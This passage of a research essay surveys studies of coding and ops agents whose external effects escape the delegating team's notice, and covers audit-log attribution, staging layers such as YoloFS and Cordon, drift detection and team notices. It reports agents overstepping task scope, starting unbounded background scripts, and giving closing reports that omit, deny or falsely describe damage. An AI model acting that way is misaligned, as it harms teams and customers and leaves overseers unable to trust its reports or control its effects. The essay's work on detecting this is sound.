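A request like "Fix the failing staging deployment" states a goal but doesn't say which actions are off limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) measured what coding agents do when requests leave such details unstated. It used 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the way a tool works. Each task had 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system.

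The agents worked in sealed containers and didn't need approval for their actions. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded an overstep if the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

| Model and harness | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 48% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
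| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 58% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

In the abstract, the share of runs that broke at least one boundary is 55.8–67.8%, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, it is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often overall because it acted most often, and its actions were no worse than those of most other models.

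Vague targets reduced accuracy the most. When the request identified the target uniquely, agents that acted did exactly the right thing 67.9% of the time. When several objects fit the description, that rate fell to 8.6%, because the agents picked a plausible one. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Agents exceeded the scope of the task in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure, though the infrastructure figure comes from only a handful of tasks. In these tasks, changing a shared mechanism affects more than the thing the user named. For other kinds of work, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. The staging repair belongs to the group with the higher rates.

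Haiku and Codex mini are the small models in their families, so stronger models may do better. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide how much a task "needed". The benchmark can't show whether a delegator would have learned that an agent had overstepped, because Ji and colleagues classified the agents' closing messages only for runs in which the agent had not acted.

### Reports that do not match the effects

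In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a few agents that had email accounts, chat and command-line access. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a "nuclear" option, resetting the email account, and she approved this twice.

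The agent Ash wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. He also had to reinstall the email software, which had taken a long time to set up.

The owner was in much the same position as a colleague, because somebody else had given the agent the task. The researcher knew about the reset because she had approved it, but the owner had not been part of the exchange. It is unclear how soon he learned of the reset.

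In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep a file up to date and monitor it. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Two other agents kept ever-growing records of their conversations with a researcher without telling their owner. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments, and the email server stopped working. Ash also told someone that it had deleted his name from its memory, although the name was still in its current conversation.

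These demonstrations don't show how often such things happen, and Shapira and colleagues state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. Their participants were looking for failures, and several people could talk to one agent, contrary to the agent software's security advice.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a bad report, because the measure counts reading a file the same as emailing a customer. If the staging repair took 59 actions, a report that covered only the five that mattered would mention 8% of them.

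*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) is more useful because it covers only runs that did damage. Of 739 such trials, 149 (20.2%) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of these there was no report at all, nearly always because the agent reached its turn limit. In at least 26 (4.2%) of the 616 reports, the agent missed or denied the damage. So delegators have more reason to check when an agent stops without reporting than when it gives a report.

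Agents were much worse at reporting effects that came from hidden code. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), the agent's commands loaded a planted file in place of the intended code module. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the final report mentioned the security issue in only 13 of them. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although the logs recorded 19 executions. Some agents left the problem out of the report even though they had remarked on it while working.

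### Why a filter on commands misses effects

Many harnesses check a command's text against a list of patterns before running it, blocking commands that look harmful and allowing familiar ones. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file misuse, explain that this works badly because an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python, and a filter has to anticipate every such method. They also explain that the same command can do different things at different times. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the script contains at the time.

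Users who try to write better rules run into the same difficulty. The longest command Codex produced in Zhong and colleagues' tests was 330 characters, most of it error handling around one small edit. A rule that matches the whole command will never apply again, and a rule that matches only its first word allows too much. Email rules would have the same problem, since blocking the email tool doesn't stop a script from sending mail through the company's server.

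### Staging, going back and asking about files

Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a layer between the agent's commands and the computer's real files. It records what a command does to files, however the command is written.

Suppose a project's lint command, which should only check code for errors, also deletes two source files. YoloFS puts the deletions in a staging area, so the two files are missing from the folder that the agent's next command uses but are still in the real folder. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed.

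An agent that finds the deletions suspicious can go back to the snapshot before the command and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect them later. At the end, the user reviews the net changes, and only the user can commit them to the real files or discard them.

Staging doesn't help with reads, because a user can't undo an agent's reading of a password. YoloFS handles reads with what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, the command pauses and the user sees the file's path, the operation and the program requesting it. The user can allow or refuse the access once, or save the answer as a rule for that path that applies to any command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access.

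In one experiment, Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8, although nobody had told it to look for any. In a lint task, it remarked that deleting files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletions.

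In the other 3 tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment behavior. The changes stayed in the staging area, so a user could still have rejected them. But in the tests a program answered the prompts instead of a human reviewer, so it is unknown how many people would reject a change that their agent had just called expected.

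The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexplained deletion stands out more than it would among the thousands of files a real build may touch.

Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine file tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder. Claude Code succeeded on 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. It prompted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Nearly all of that reduction came from work inside the project, where prompts fell from 0.8 per task to none, while for files outside it they fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

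YoloFS gives the delegator a much better account of file changes than a closing report does, but colleagues don't see it.

### Four classes of external effect

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the same approach might work for databases and cloud services, but they tested it only on files. Every file change on a computer goes through the file system, so one layer can catch them all, whereas external effects have no such common path. A harness can record the tool calls it makes, but not necessarily what a script sends over the network.

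Whether an approach like this can work also depends on the effect. For this purpose, external effects fall into four classes:

- Someone can stage the effect, so that nothing happens until a person approves it. An email draft works this way, and so does an infrastructure plan, which lists proposed changes to servers before anyone applies them.
- The effect happens, but for a limited time someone can reverse it completely, as with Railway's soft delete.
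- Someone can only compensate for the effect with a further action, such as closing a ticket that the vendor's staff have already read.
- Nobody can undo the effect. Examples are a message that someone has read and a secret that has leaked.

Waghmare and Sufi use a similar scale with five classes, from no effect to irreversible. They call an action restorable only if something recorded the earlier state, the person or agent who acted has the access needed to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. External effects often don't meet the last condition. Their registry includes 203 tools that change something, and they label 115 of these irreversible. The labels are drafts made with AI help. When one of them reviewed a sample while seeing AI suggestions, he agreed with the draft labels only about half the time. When he disagreed, he usually chose a worse class.

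All four external effects in the staging example could have been staged, but the agent staged none of them. That left them in the following classes.

| Effect | How someone could have staged it | Class after the agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the customer contact | As a draft | Nobody can undo it once the contact has read it |
| Vendor ticket | As a draft | Compensation only: someone can close it, but the vendor has seen the pasted log |
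| Webhook | As a proposed change to the settings | Undo window: deleting it leaves nothing behind until the vendor's service sends its first notification |
| Larger database | As an infrastructure plan | Compensation only: moving it back stops the extra charge but doesn't refund what the team has spent |

An effect's class can get worse with time, so it matters how soon people find out. The team can safely remove the webhook on Thursday evening, but by the following week it may have sent dozens of notifications to the deployment server, and somebody has to work out what they set off. If the log in the ticket contained a password, the team can replace the password only after someone learns it was there.

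### Holding effects back

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, tried staging actions that have effects outside the computer. Their system holds messages and calls to outside services in an "effect outbox" while the agent works, then checks the whole task before releasing any of them. This catches problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent may read a log containing a secret key, summarize the log and prepare a chat message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable, but the message could expose the key.

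Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without it, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Rules based on existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. This result is limited because they built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for. They also note that after an effect leaves the outbox, Cordon can only record it and help compensate for it.

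Holding every effect until the end would have caused problems in the staging example. The customer would have learned that staging was down only after it was working again, and the vendor would have started on the ticket hours late. The agent could not have finished, because the import needed the larger database. A useful outbox has to release some effects early, so somebody has to decide which ones.

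If it is too late to hold an effect back, the team has to compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automate this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the work fails. STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them. For the staging repair, compensating would mean shrinking the database, deleting the webhook, closing the ticket and sending the customer another message, which would not remove the first one from their inbox.

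An agent that improvises its own recovery can make things worse. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after some of its changes to outside apps had gone through. They estimate that the agent's next attempt did lasting harm in 24.6% of these cases. Two thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an effect that had already happened, and the rest deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

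Undoing an agent's action can also destroy a colleague's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit always erased a later edit by someone else. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if the two edits overlapped. In the database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also removed a row that someone had added since. Colleagues therefore need to know about the undo as well as the original action.

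Making actions reversible may also reduce how much agents report. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record. Agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible, and 11 of the 12 that went ahead told the user in at most half of those runs. That may be reasonable for one user with an undo button, but it is worse for a team, because a colleague who could undo the action has to hear about it before the undo window closes.

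### Approval prompts reach one person

Colleagues don't see an agent's approval prompts, and the delegator, who does, may not read them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be sensible. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) has more direct evidence, though from only 16 people describing their own habits. Three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. That choice stops prompts for later calls of the same kind. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

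Prompts for external effects tend to be the least informative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users get good previews of file edits and of whole plans, but most prompts in products show a raw command on one line. Users also see no prompt for actions that a policy allows without approval. In simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker could split a payment into pieces too small to need approval unless the policy also limited the total.

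Asking a person before every action that is hard to undo would produce frequent prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs against a gate that asks before any call outside their two mildest classes. It would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is bearable for someone supervising one agent, but someone supervising a dozen would get prompts all day.

Researchers are testing better approval prompts, again on the people who approve the actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested whether showing an action's cumulative consequences improves people's choices, with 80 volunteers each making 12 decisions in one of four interfaces. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and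 travel.

None of these experiments measured whether a delegator's colleagues knew about an agent's external effects, and no other published experiment that did has turned up. *Out of sync* (2026) did study whole teams, following 17 student teams (48 students) through five weeks with an AI teammate. But it measured the language students used, which doesn't show whether they knew what the agent had done.

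A small experiment could test this with pairs of people who share a repository. One person gives an agent a task like the staging repair while their partner does unrelated work. Half of the partners see only the commit, and the other half also see a list of the agent's external effects. The next day, the researchers ask each partner what the agent did and what they would tell the customer who calls about the email.

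## Logs, agent accounts and notices that bring effects back to the team

In that experiment, the researchers would give the partners a list of the agent's external effects. In a working company, somebody has to produce that list, which takes four steps. The first is attribution, or telling the agent's actions apart from a person's. The second is capture, or recording the actions and the changes they cause. The third is comparison, or checking the agent's own summary against the record. The last is delivery, or putting the result where the team will see it.

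Software companies document attribution and capture in detail, but documentation shows only what a product should record. Published tests are rare at every step.

### Whose name is on the action

In Google Cloud's audit logs, the main identity field holds the email address of the authenticated user or service account (an account for a program). An agent that uses a developer's login therefore appears as the developer.

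The remedy is to give the agent its own account, called an agent identity. Google Cloud gives each agent on three of its hosting services an identity that other programs don't share by default. When such an agent acts on a user's behalf, the logs show both the agent and the user. But a coding agent on a developer's laptop doesn't run on any of these services. Each identity also belongs to a single installation, so an agent that is reinstalled gets a new identity even if its name and code stay the same. A saved search for the old identity would then miss its later actions.

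Microsoft marks agents in the logs of Entra, its service for managing accounts, with a property called `agentType`. Any value other than `notAgentic` means that an agent was involved, and administrators can filter sign-ins by whether an agent made them. Agents can sign in with their own permissions or a user's, so their sign-ins can appear in any of the four sign-in logs. According to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*, companies' existing rules and alerts do not recognize the new values. A company could therefore log every agent sign-in without its alerts covering any of them. Microsoft rates the work of updating the alerts as low.

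According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, a log entry for an agent's action marks the actor as an agent, gives the ID of the session that produced the event, and names the person who started the session. A reader can use these fields to trace a pull request to the session behind it and find the person to ask. The search that page suggests finds Copilot, GitHub's own agent, but another company's agent that uses a developer's access token would presumably appear as the developer. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* shows that ordinary entries can include the token's ID, so a team that gives its agent a separate token could still pick out the agent's entries.

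AWS, Amazon's cloud service, marks the request instead of the account. It expects agents to use a developer's existing credentials. Its own MCP servers, which pass agents' requests on to AWS services, add one key to each request showing that it came through such a server and another showing which server. Companies can use these keys in rules, for example to let agents read stored files but not delete them. But only those servers add the keys, so if the staging database were on AWS and the agent enlarged it by running the ordinary AWS command-line program with the developer's login, the log entry would look like the developer's own work. The agent may choose between these two methods itself, so one session can leave both marked and unmarked entries.

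The nearest thing to a test of attribution comes from a security researcher. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, staged a case in May 2026 in which an agent sent an email on his behalf to an outside address, with the subject "Here is your invoice". Then he investigated it as a security team would:

1. The mail system's log gave the time, the recipient, the subject, his own address and an ID number for the agent. It did not give the agent's name, and the network address in it belonged to Microsoft.
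2. He used two identifiers from that entry to find the matching request in a second log, which held the real network address.
3. A third log, of sign-ins, gave the agent's name, Agent001, and the permissions it had received, including permission to send mail.

No field recorded that the agent had acted on his behalf, so Graeber inferred it from a combination of two values. He could interpret them because he had reproduced each kind of agent sign-in and compared the results. Attribution worked, but attributing a single email took access to three logs and an expert who already knew the answer.

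The mail log also shows that the agent's request had turned off saving a copy to the sent items. If the agent in the staging example did the same, the developer could check their own sent mail on Thursday evening and find no copy of what the agent sent.

Attribution inside the company doesn't help outsiders, either. What the customer contact sees depends on how the agent signs in:

| How the agent signs in | Whom the company's log names | Whom the customer sees as sender |
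|---|---|---|
| With the developer's own login | The developer | The developer |
| With its own identity, on the developer's behalf | Both, possibly in separate logs | The developer |
| With its own user account | The agent | The agent |

Microsoft offers the last arrangement too. Red Canary, the security company that published Graeber's work, describes "agent users", which have accounts like an employee's and can send email or post in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. This arrangement is the clearest for people who receive the messages, but the log may not show which employee asked for them.

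### Recording the call or the change

A company can record what an agent does where its calls leave the agent, either in the harness or at a gateway, a server through which all the company's agents send their calls. It can also record the agent's actions in the system that the calls change.

AWS's MCP server works as a gateway of this kind. AWS records each call in CloudTrail, its audit log, with an exact copy of the request, the caller, the time, a session ID and whether the call returned an error. Someone with access could use the session ID to list everything the agent did through that server on Thursday afternoon. They would need to be careful, because the log files are in no particular order and the tool names in them may lack a prefix that the agent's own program shows. The exact copy is also a risk, because it would include any password the agent had put in the request.

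A gateway log omits calls that bypass the gateway, and a harness log omits whatever a script does after the agent starts it. The changed system's log records the change whichever program made it, but it seldom contains the reason, and if the system belongs to a vendor, the team may not be able to open the log. A company therefore needs both the harness log and the changed system's log. If a call in the harness log has no matching change, the call probably failed or the system's log is incomplete. If a change has no matching call, a script or another person probably made it.

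Some changes are logged more dependably than others. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* separates Admin Activity logs, which record configuration changes and which customers can't turn off, from Data Access logs, which record reads and writes of the customer's own data. Enlarging a database would appear in the first and changing a row in the second, so a team that relies on its logs has to check that it has both.

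The records also expire. GitHub shows agents' events for the last 180 days. In September 2025, AWS (2025) released a server that lets AI assistants search CloudTrail, whose standard history goes back 90 days. The developer with the oversized Azure database found out after six months. By then, AWS's standard history would no longer have shown who created such a database, so somebody would have needed to set up a longer-lasting record beforehand.

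### What tools declare about themselves

Two of the Model Context Protocol's four hints, described earlier, seem useful for identifying calls with external effects, because they concern destruction and contact with outside systems. However, each tool's publisher writes its hints, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. Its *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the reference for programmers, advises programs never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

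If a hint wrongly marks an email-sending tool as read-only, a harness that records every call and uses hints only to sort the list will put the email near the bottom, but one that skips read-only tools to save space will leave it out. So it is safer to record every call and use hints only for display, at least with tools from outside publishers.

The hints might become more useful. A preview draft of the project's blog post, on MCP Blog (2026), described two new ones, one for tools that can send data out of the system and one for tools with reversible effects. Both would help fill in a notice to colleagues. The published post named neither, although it listed five open proposals for new hints. A working group is also considering whether a tool could attach hints to each response. In the staging example, the response could then show that this particular email had gone to a customer.

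OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs keep of their own operation. A record of one run is a trace, made up of spans that each cover one operation, such as a database query. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations for starting an agent and executing a tool, and fields for the conversation and the agent's name, ID and version. If every harness followed these conventions, one program could read the traces of a team's different agents and pull out all the tool calls.

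Two harnesses may still describe the same call differently, because the conventions have the status "Development" and products that followed an older version should keep using it by default. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Recording the text of messages is optional because the text is likely to contain personal information, so a trace may well lack the prompt that would explain the goal.

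TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a programmer tracing a fault, not an auditor. The fields identify the software that ran but not who authorized it or under what limits. A colleague's needs are closer to the auditor's, because when faced with the enlarged database, they would first look for the person who asked for the repair.

Another weakness of traces is that companies using them to look for slow or failing programs often keep only a sample. OpenTelemetry lists fields that help a program choose which spans to keep. A sample of one run in a hundred is enough to estimate how long a database takes to answer, but it would usually miss the run in which an agent emailed a customer.

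Capture has been tested best on files, where YoloFS recorded every change a command made. Cordon caught messages and outside calls only if the agent sent them through its outbox. Nobody seems to have tested how much of an agent's work outside the workspace would show up in a company's ordinary gateway and audit logs combined.

### Checking the summary against the logs

Suppose the logs for the staging example are complete and record four external effects. In its closing summary, the agent lists three actions outside the repository: emailing the customer contact, opening a vendor ticket and posting a notice in the support department's channel, but that channel has no such notice.

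| Effect | In the logs | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the customer contact | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor ticket | Yes | Yes |
| Webhook | Yes | No |
| Larger database | Yes | No |
| Notice to the support department | No | Yes |

A summary with three items and a log with four look like a near match, but only two items are the same. If *L* is the set of effects in the logs and *S* the set in the summary, the share of effects that the agent reported is

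|*L* ∩ *S*| / |*L*| = 2 / 4 = 50%.

The share of the agent's claims that nothing supports is

|*S* \ *L*| / |*S*| = 1 / 3 = 33%.

The developer has to respond to the two errors differently, by telling colleagues about the webhook and the database and by posting the notice to the support department. Without the notice, support staff would take Friday's calls about staging uninformed.

The 50% figure also weights all four effects equally. The team would probably have learned of the email and the ticket anyway, because the customer and the vendor may reply. The agent left out the webhook and the larger database, which produce no reply and so were the effects the team was least likely to discover on its own.

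Both shares depend on the logs, and incomplete logs can make an agent look better than it is. If the team can't see the settings log of the vendor's service, the webhook is left out of the comparison. The logs then show three effects and the summary includes two of them, so the reported share rises to 67%.

Borrowed credentials cause bigger problems. Suppose the agent has its own account with the vendor but uses the developer's login for email and the cloud. A search for the agent's events now finds only the ticket and the webhook. The summary names one of those two, so the reported share is still 50%, but the true claim about the email now looks false, and nobody can tell from the search that the summary omits the database.

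Searching the developer's account as well would find the email and the database, along with everything the developer did that afternoon. If the developer sent six emails from the meeting, the logs would hold ten events and the reported share would fall to 20%. Somebody would have to ask the developer which emails they had sent themselves. If the agent used the developer's login everywhere, a search for agent events would find none, and the share would be undefined (0 / 0).

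An agent's true claim looks false until the matching log entry arrives. In Graeber's case, the sign-in record is time-stamped about two minutes after the sign-in, and other systems may be slower. It is sensible to compare the agent's account with the log when the run ends and again the next day.

A program can match a harness log with an audit log by request ID, much as Graeber matched his. The agent's summary is harder to match because it is ordinary prose, and a person or program has to decide whether "let the customer know" refers to the email in the log. Agents could avoid this problem by giving the request ID beside each claim. AWS's *CloudTrail*, a workshop exercise, has participants ask their own agent to find the calls it made through the MCP server. This is a good way to learn what the log contains, but it is a weak check, since an agent that left the webhook out of its summary may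 also leave it out of the comparison.

Researchers made such comparisons in the studies of unreliable reports described earlier, but they controlled the environment and had a complete record. An office has several partial logs from different vendors. Until somebody tries the method on those, it is unclear how many mismatches would be real omissions rather than gaps in the logs.

### Drift detection

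Many companies describe their servers and databases in files kept in their repository, and a program such as Terraform creates the real ones from those files. Drift is a difference between what the files declare and what exists. A drift detector gets the actual settings from the cloud provider, compares them with the declared ones and lists the differences.

In the staging example, the file still declares the cheaper database tier. A nightly check would list the difference on Friday morning, weeks before the invoice arrives. Because the check doesn't rely on the agent's account or summary, it would work even if the agent had used the developer's login and not reported the change. This makes it a useful backup when attribution fails.

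But it would find only one of the four external effects. An email or a ticket is not a resource that anyone declares, and the webhook would appear only if the team had also declared its settings at the vendor. Drift detection has other gaps as well:

- It can miss new resources, because the basic comparison starts from the declared ones. The agent in the Azure case created its database and the duplicates from nothing, so a basic check might have passed every night for six months.
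- It skips settings that the files leave out or that the team has told it to ignore.
- It misses changes that somebody reverses between two checks, such as opening a database to the internet for an hour.
- The result is a difference without a person or a reason, so a colleague still has to search the audit log.

Drift can also lead to the agent's change being undone. These programs treat the files as correct, so the next routine deployment will normally move the database back to the cheaper tier. The program lists the change before making it, but a colleague who is deploying something else may skim the list. The import of test data then runs out of memory again, and neither the colleague nor the developer knows why. The team could prevent this by instructing the agent to change the file, commit it and let the usual deployment enlarge the database. There is then no drift, and the change appears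 in the repository, where the team already looks.

### Where the notice appears

The last step is to deliver the result to colleagues. GitLab, a code host like GitHub, gives the most detailed rules of the companies whose documentation covers delivery. The rules are for its own agents, but GitLab wants custom agents to follow them too.

When an agent starts work on an issue or a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), it posts one comment that mentions the person who started the run. While it works, it edits that comment instead of posting new ones. When it finishes or needs a person, it posts a new comment with a summary and next steps and mentions whoever has to act. It posts a final summary even if the run fails. The comment links to the details, including every tool call and its result, in a separate Sessions tab.

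Editing one comment instead of posting new ones is meant to limit notifications and reduce the load on GitLab's database. A new comment with a mention creates a to-do item or an email for the person it names. Had the staging team used this pattern, anyone who opened the issue at three on Thursday would have seen that an agent was at work and who had started it.

This pattern can miss external effects because the agent writes the summary and may leave them out. If it leaves out the email, the only other trace is in the Sessions tab, which GitLab expects people to use mainly for troubleshooting. The rule about failed runs is a good one, because agents in the database study often ended without a report, but an agent that has reached its turn limit can't write anything. The harness would have to post for it, and could also add the external effects from its own log to every final comment.

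GitLab gives no evidence that people read these comments or learn from them. The guide still has "to do" notes in place of templates and example prompts.

A comment is one of four obvious routes, and they differ in whom they reach and how soon.

| Route | Who is likely to see it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the pull request or ticket | The delegator and any reviewer | When the run ends | Colleagues often don't open it |
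| Post in the team's channel | Whoever is in the chat | Within minutes | It interrupts other conversations |
| Daily digest | The whole team, in principle | The next morning | It is late for anything urgent |
| Notice to the owner of the affected system | One person who can judge the change | Within minutes | The company needs a current list of owners |

The evidence about review in earlier sections counts against relying on the pull request alone, since one person usually handles it. A message in the team channel reaches more people, but one participant in Qadri and colleagues' study found an agent's messages so distracting that the team chat lost its focus. That agent was posting opinions and suggestions. A single line per run might be less distracting, though nobody has tested it.

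From a digest at nine on Friday, the staging team would have learned about all four effects three days before the customer called, though it might have been too late for the customer's test session that day. A notice to an owner suits effects like the larger database, because the person who handles the cloud bill can quickly tell whether the new price is reasonable. Such notices are also fairly easy to automate. GitHub recommends webhooks over searching the audit log for learning when a certain kind of event occurs, and other services that offer webhooks could alert an owner in the same way.

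A team could reasonably choose where to report an effect by how long it stays reversible. Effects that somebody has to deal with today go to the owner or the channel, and the rest go into the digest. Every entry can still appear on the pull request without interrupting anyone.

### The fields of an entry

Graeber's summary of the suspicious email answers who, what, when, where, from which network address and how. Those are an investigator's questions. A colleague needs fewer technical details and some facts that no audit log contains, such as whether anyone can still undo the change. For the staging database, a useful entry might look like this:

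| Field | Example | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The staging database moved to a more expensive tier | Audit log |
| Where | The company's cloud account, with a link to the database | Audit log |
| When | Thursday, 4:20 p.m. | Audit log |
| On whose behalf | The developer, through a coding agent, with a link to the session | Identity or harness log |
| Why | The import of test data ran out of memory | The agent; the developer can correct it |
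| Can someone undo it, and until when? | Yes, with no deadline, but the extra charge grows daily and the import will fail again | A person's judgment or the service's rules |
| Who is affected | Whoever pays the cloud bill; anyone testing on staging | The team's list of owners |

The last two fields need the most work. "Reversible" is too vague to act on, so the entry should give a time or a condition. For the webhook, the condition is the vendor's first notification. Nobody can undo the email, so its entry should state what the customer now believes, because the team may have to correct that belief. Automatic labels may be poor here, because Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer often disagreed with the draft labels in their registry.

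"Who is affected" includes outsiders, who may need a separate message. An entry for the email would name the customer contact, so that a colleague who takes their call on Monday can find it by searching for the name. The link to the session may have to be private because people are uneasy about being watched. Even if the link is removed, the name of the person who can answer questions is worth keeping.

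### Where notices still fail

**One effect can set off others.** Suppose an agent creates a webhook that restarts staging when a vendor's service changes status, and the status changes at two in the morning, hours after the agent's run ended. The deployment server logs the restart under the vendor's service or the server's own account, and the harness log doesn't include it because the run was over. The team can't attribute the restart to the agent unless it knows about the webhook. It helps to treat webhooks, scheduled jobs and new access rights as continuing effects, and to keep their entries open until somebody removes the effects or agrees to keep them.

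**Colleagues can't open most of the logs.** GitHub restricts its log of agents' events to enterprise owners. Microsoft's sign-in logs require at least the Reports Reader role, which an ordinary member of a software team is unlikely to have. These restrictions make sense because the same logs record what every employee does. GitHub is also testing a way to send a company the full text of requests to Copilot and its responses, which are even more sensitive. So someone with access has to set up a program that copies out only the agents' entries, and only the fields that colleagues need. Until then, only administrators can find out what an agent did, and they have no particular interest in the staging deployment.

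**Each step adds delay.** In the earlier example of a Railway volume deleted at four on a Friday afternoon, the comparison might run at midnight, the digest go out at nine on Saturday, and a colleague read it at nine on Monday. Every part would have worked as intended, but the colleague would have learned of the deletion 17 hours after the undo period ended. Hourly comparisons would have helped only if the notice also reached someone over the weekend. When an effect can be undone only before a deadline, the notice has to go to someone on duty.

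**People may not read the entries.** In Google's study, people already ignored some of what the agent wrote. If a team's agents do 40 tasks a day with four external effects each, that makes 160 entries, more than anyone will read. So a filter has to choose perhaps eight of them, and the quality of the notices depends mostly on that filter.

When the filter wrongly drops an entry, the mistake is as hard to notice as the effect the entry recorded. The team can keep the full list searchable, so that a colleague who gets a puzzling phone call can look up the customer's name. Someone could also read ten dropped entries each week and consider whether a colleague would have wanted to know about them. If the answer is yes more than occasionally, the filter's rules need changing. The team could ask people to confirm that they have read the most serious entries, but if it asks too often, they will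 click through the requests as they do with approval prompts.
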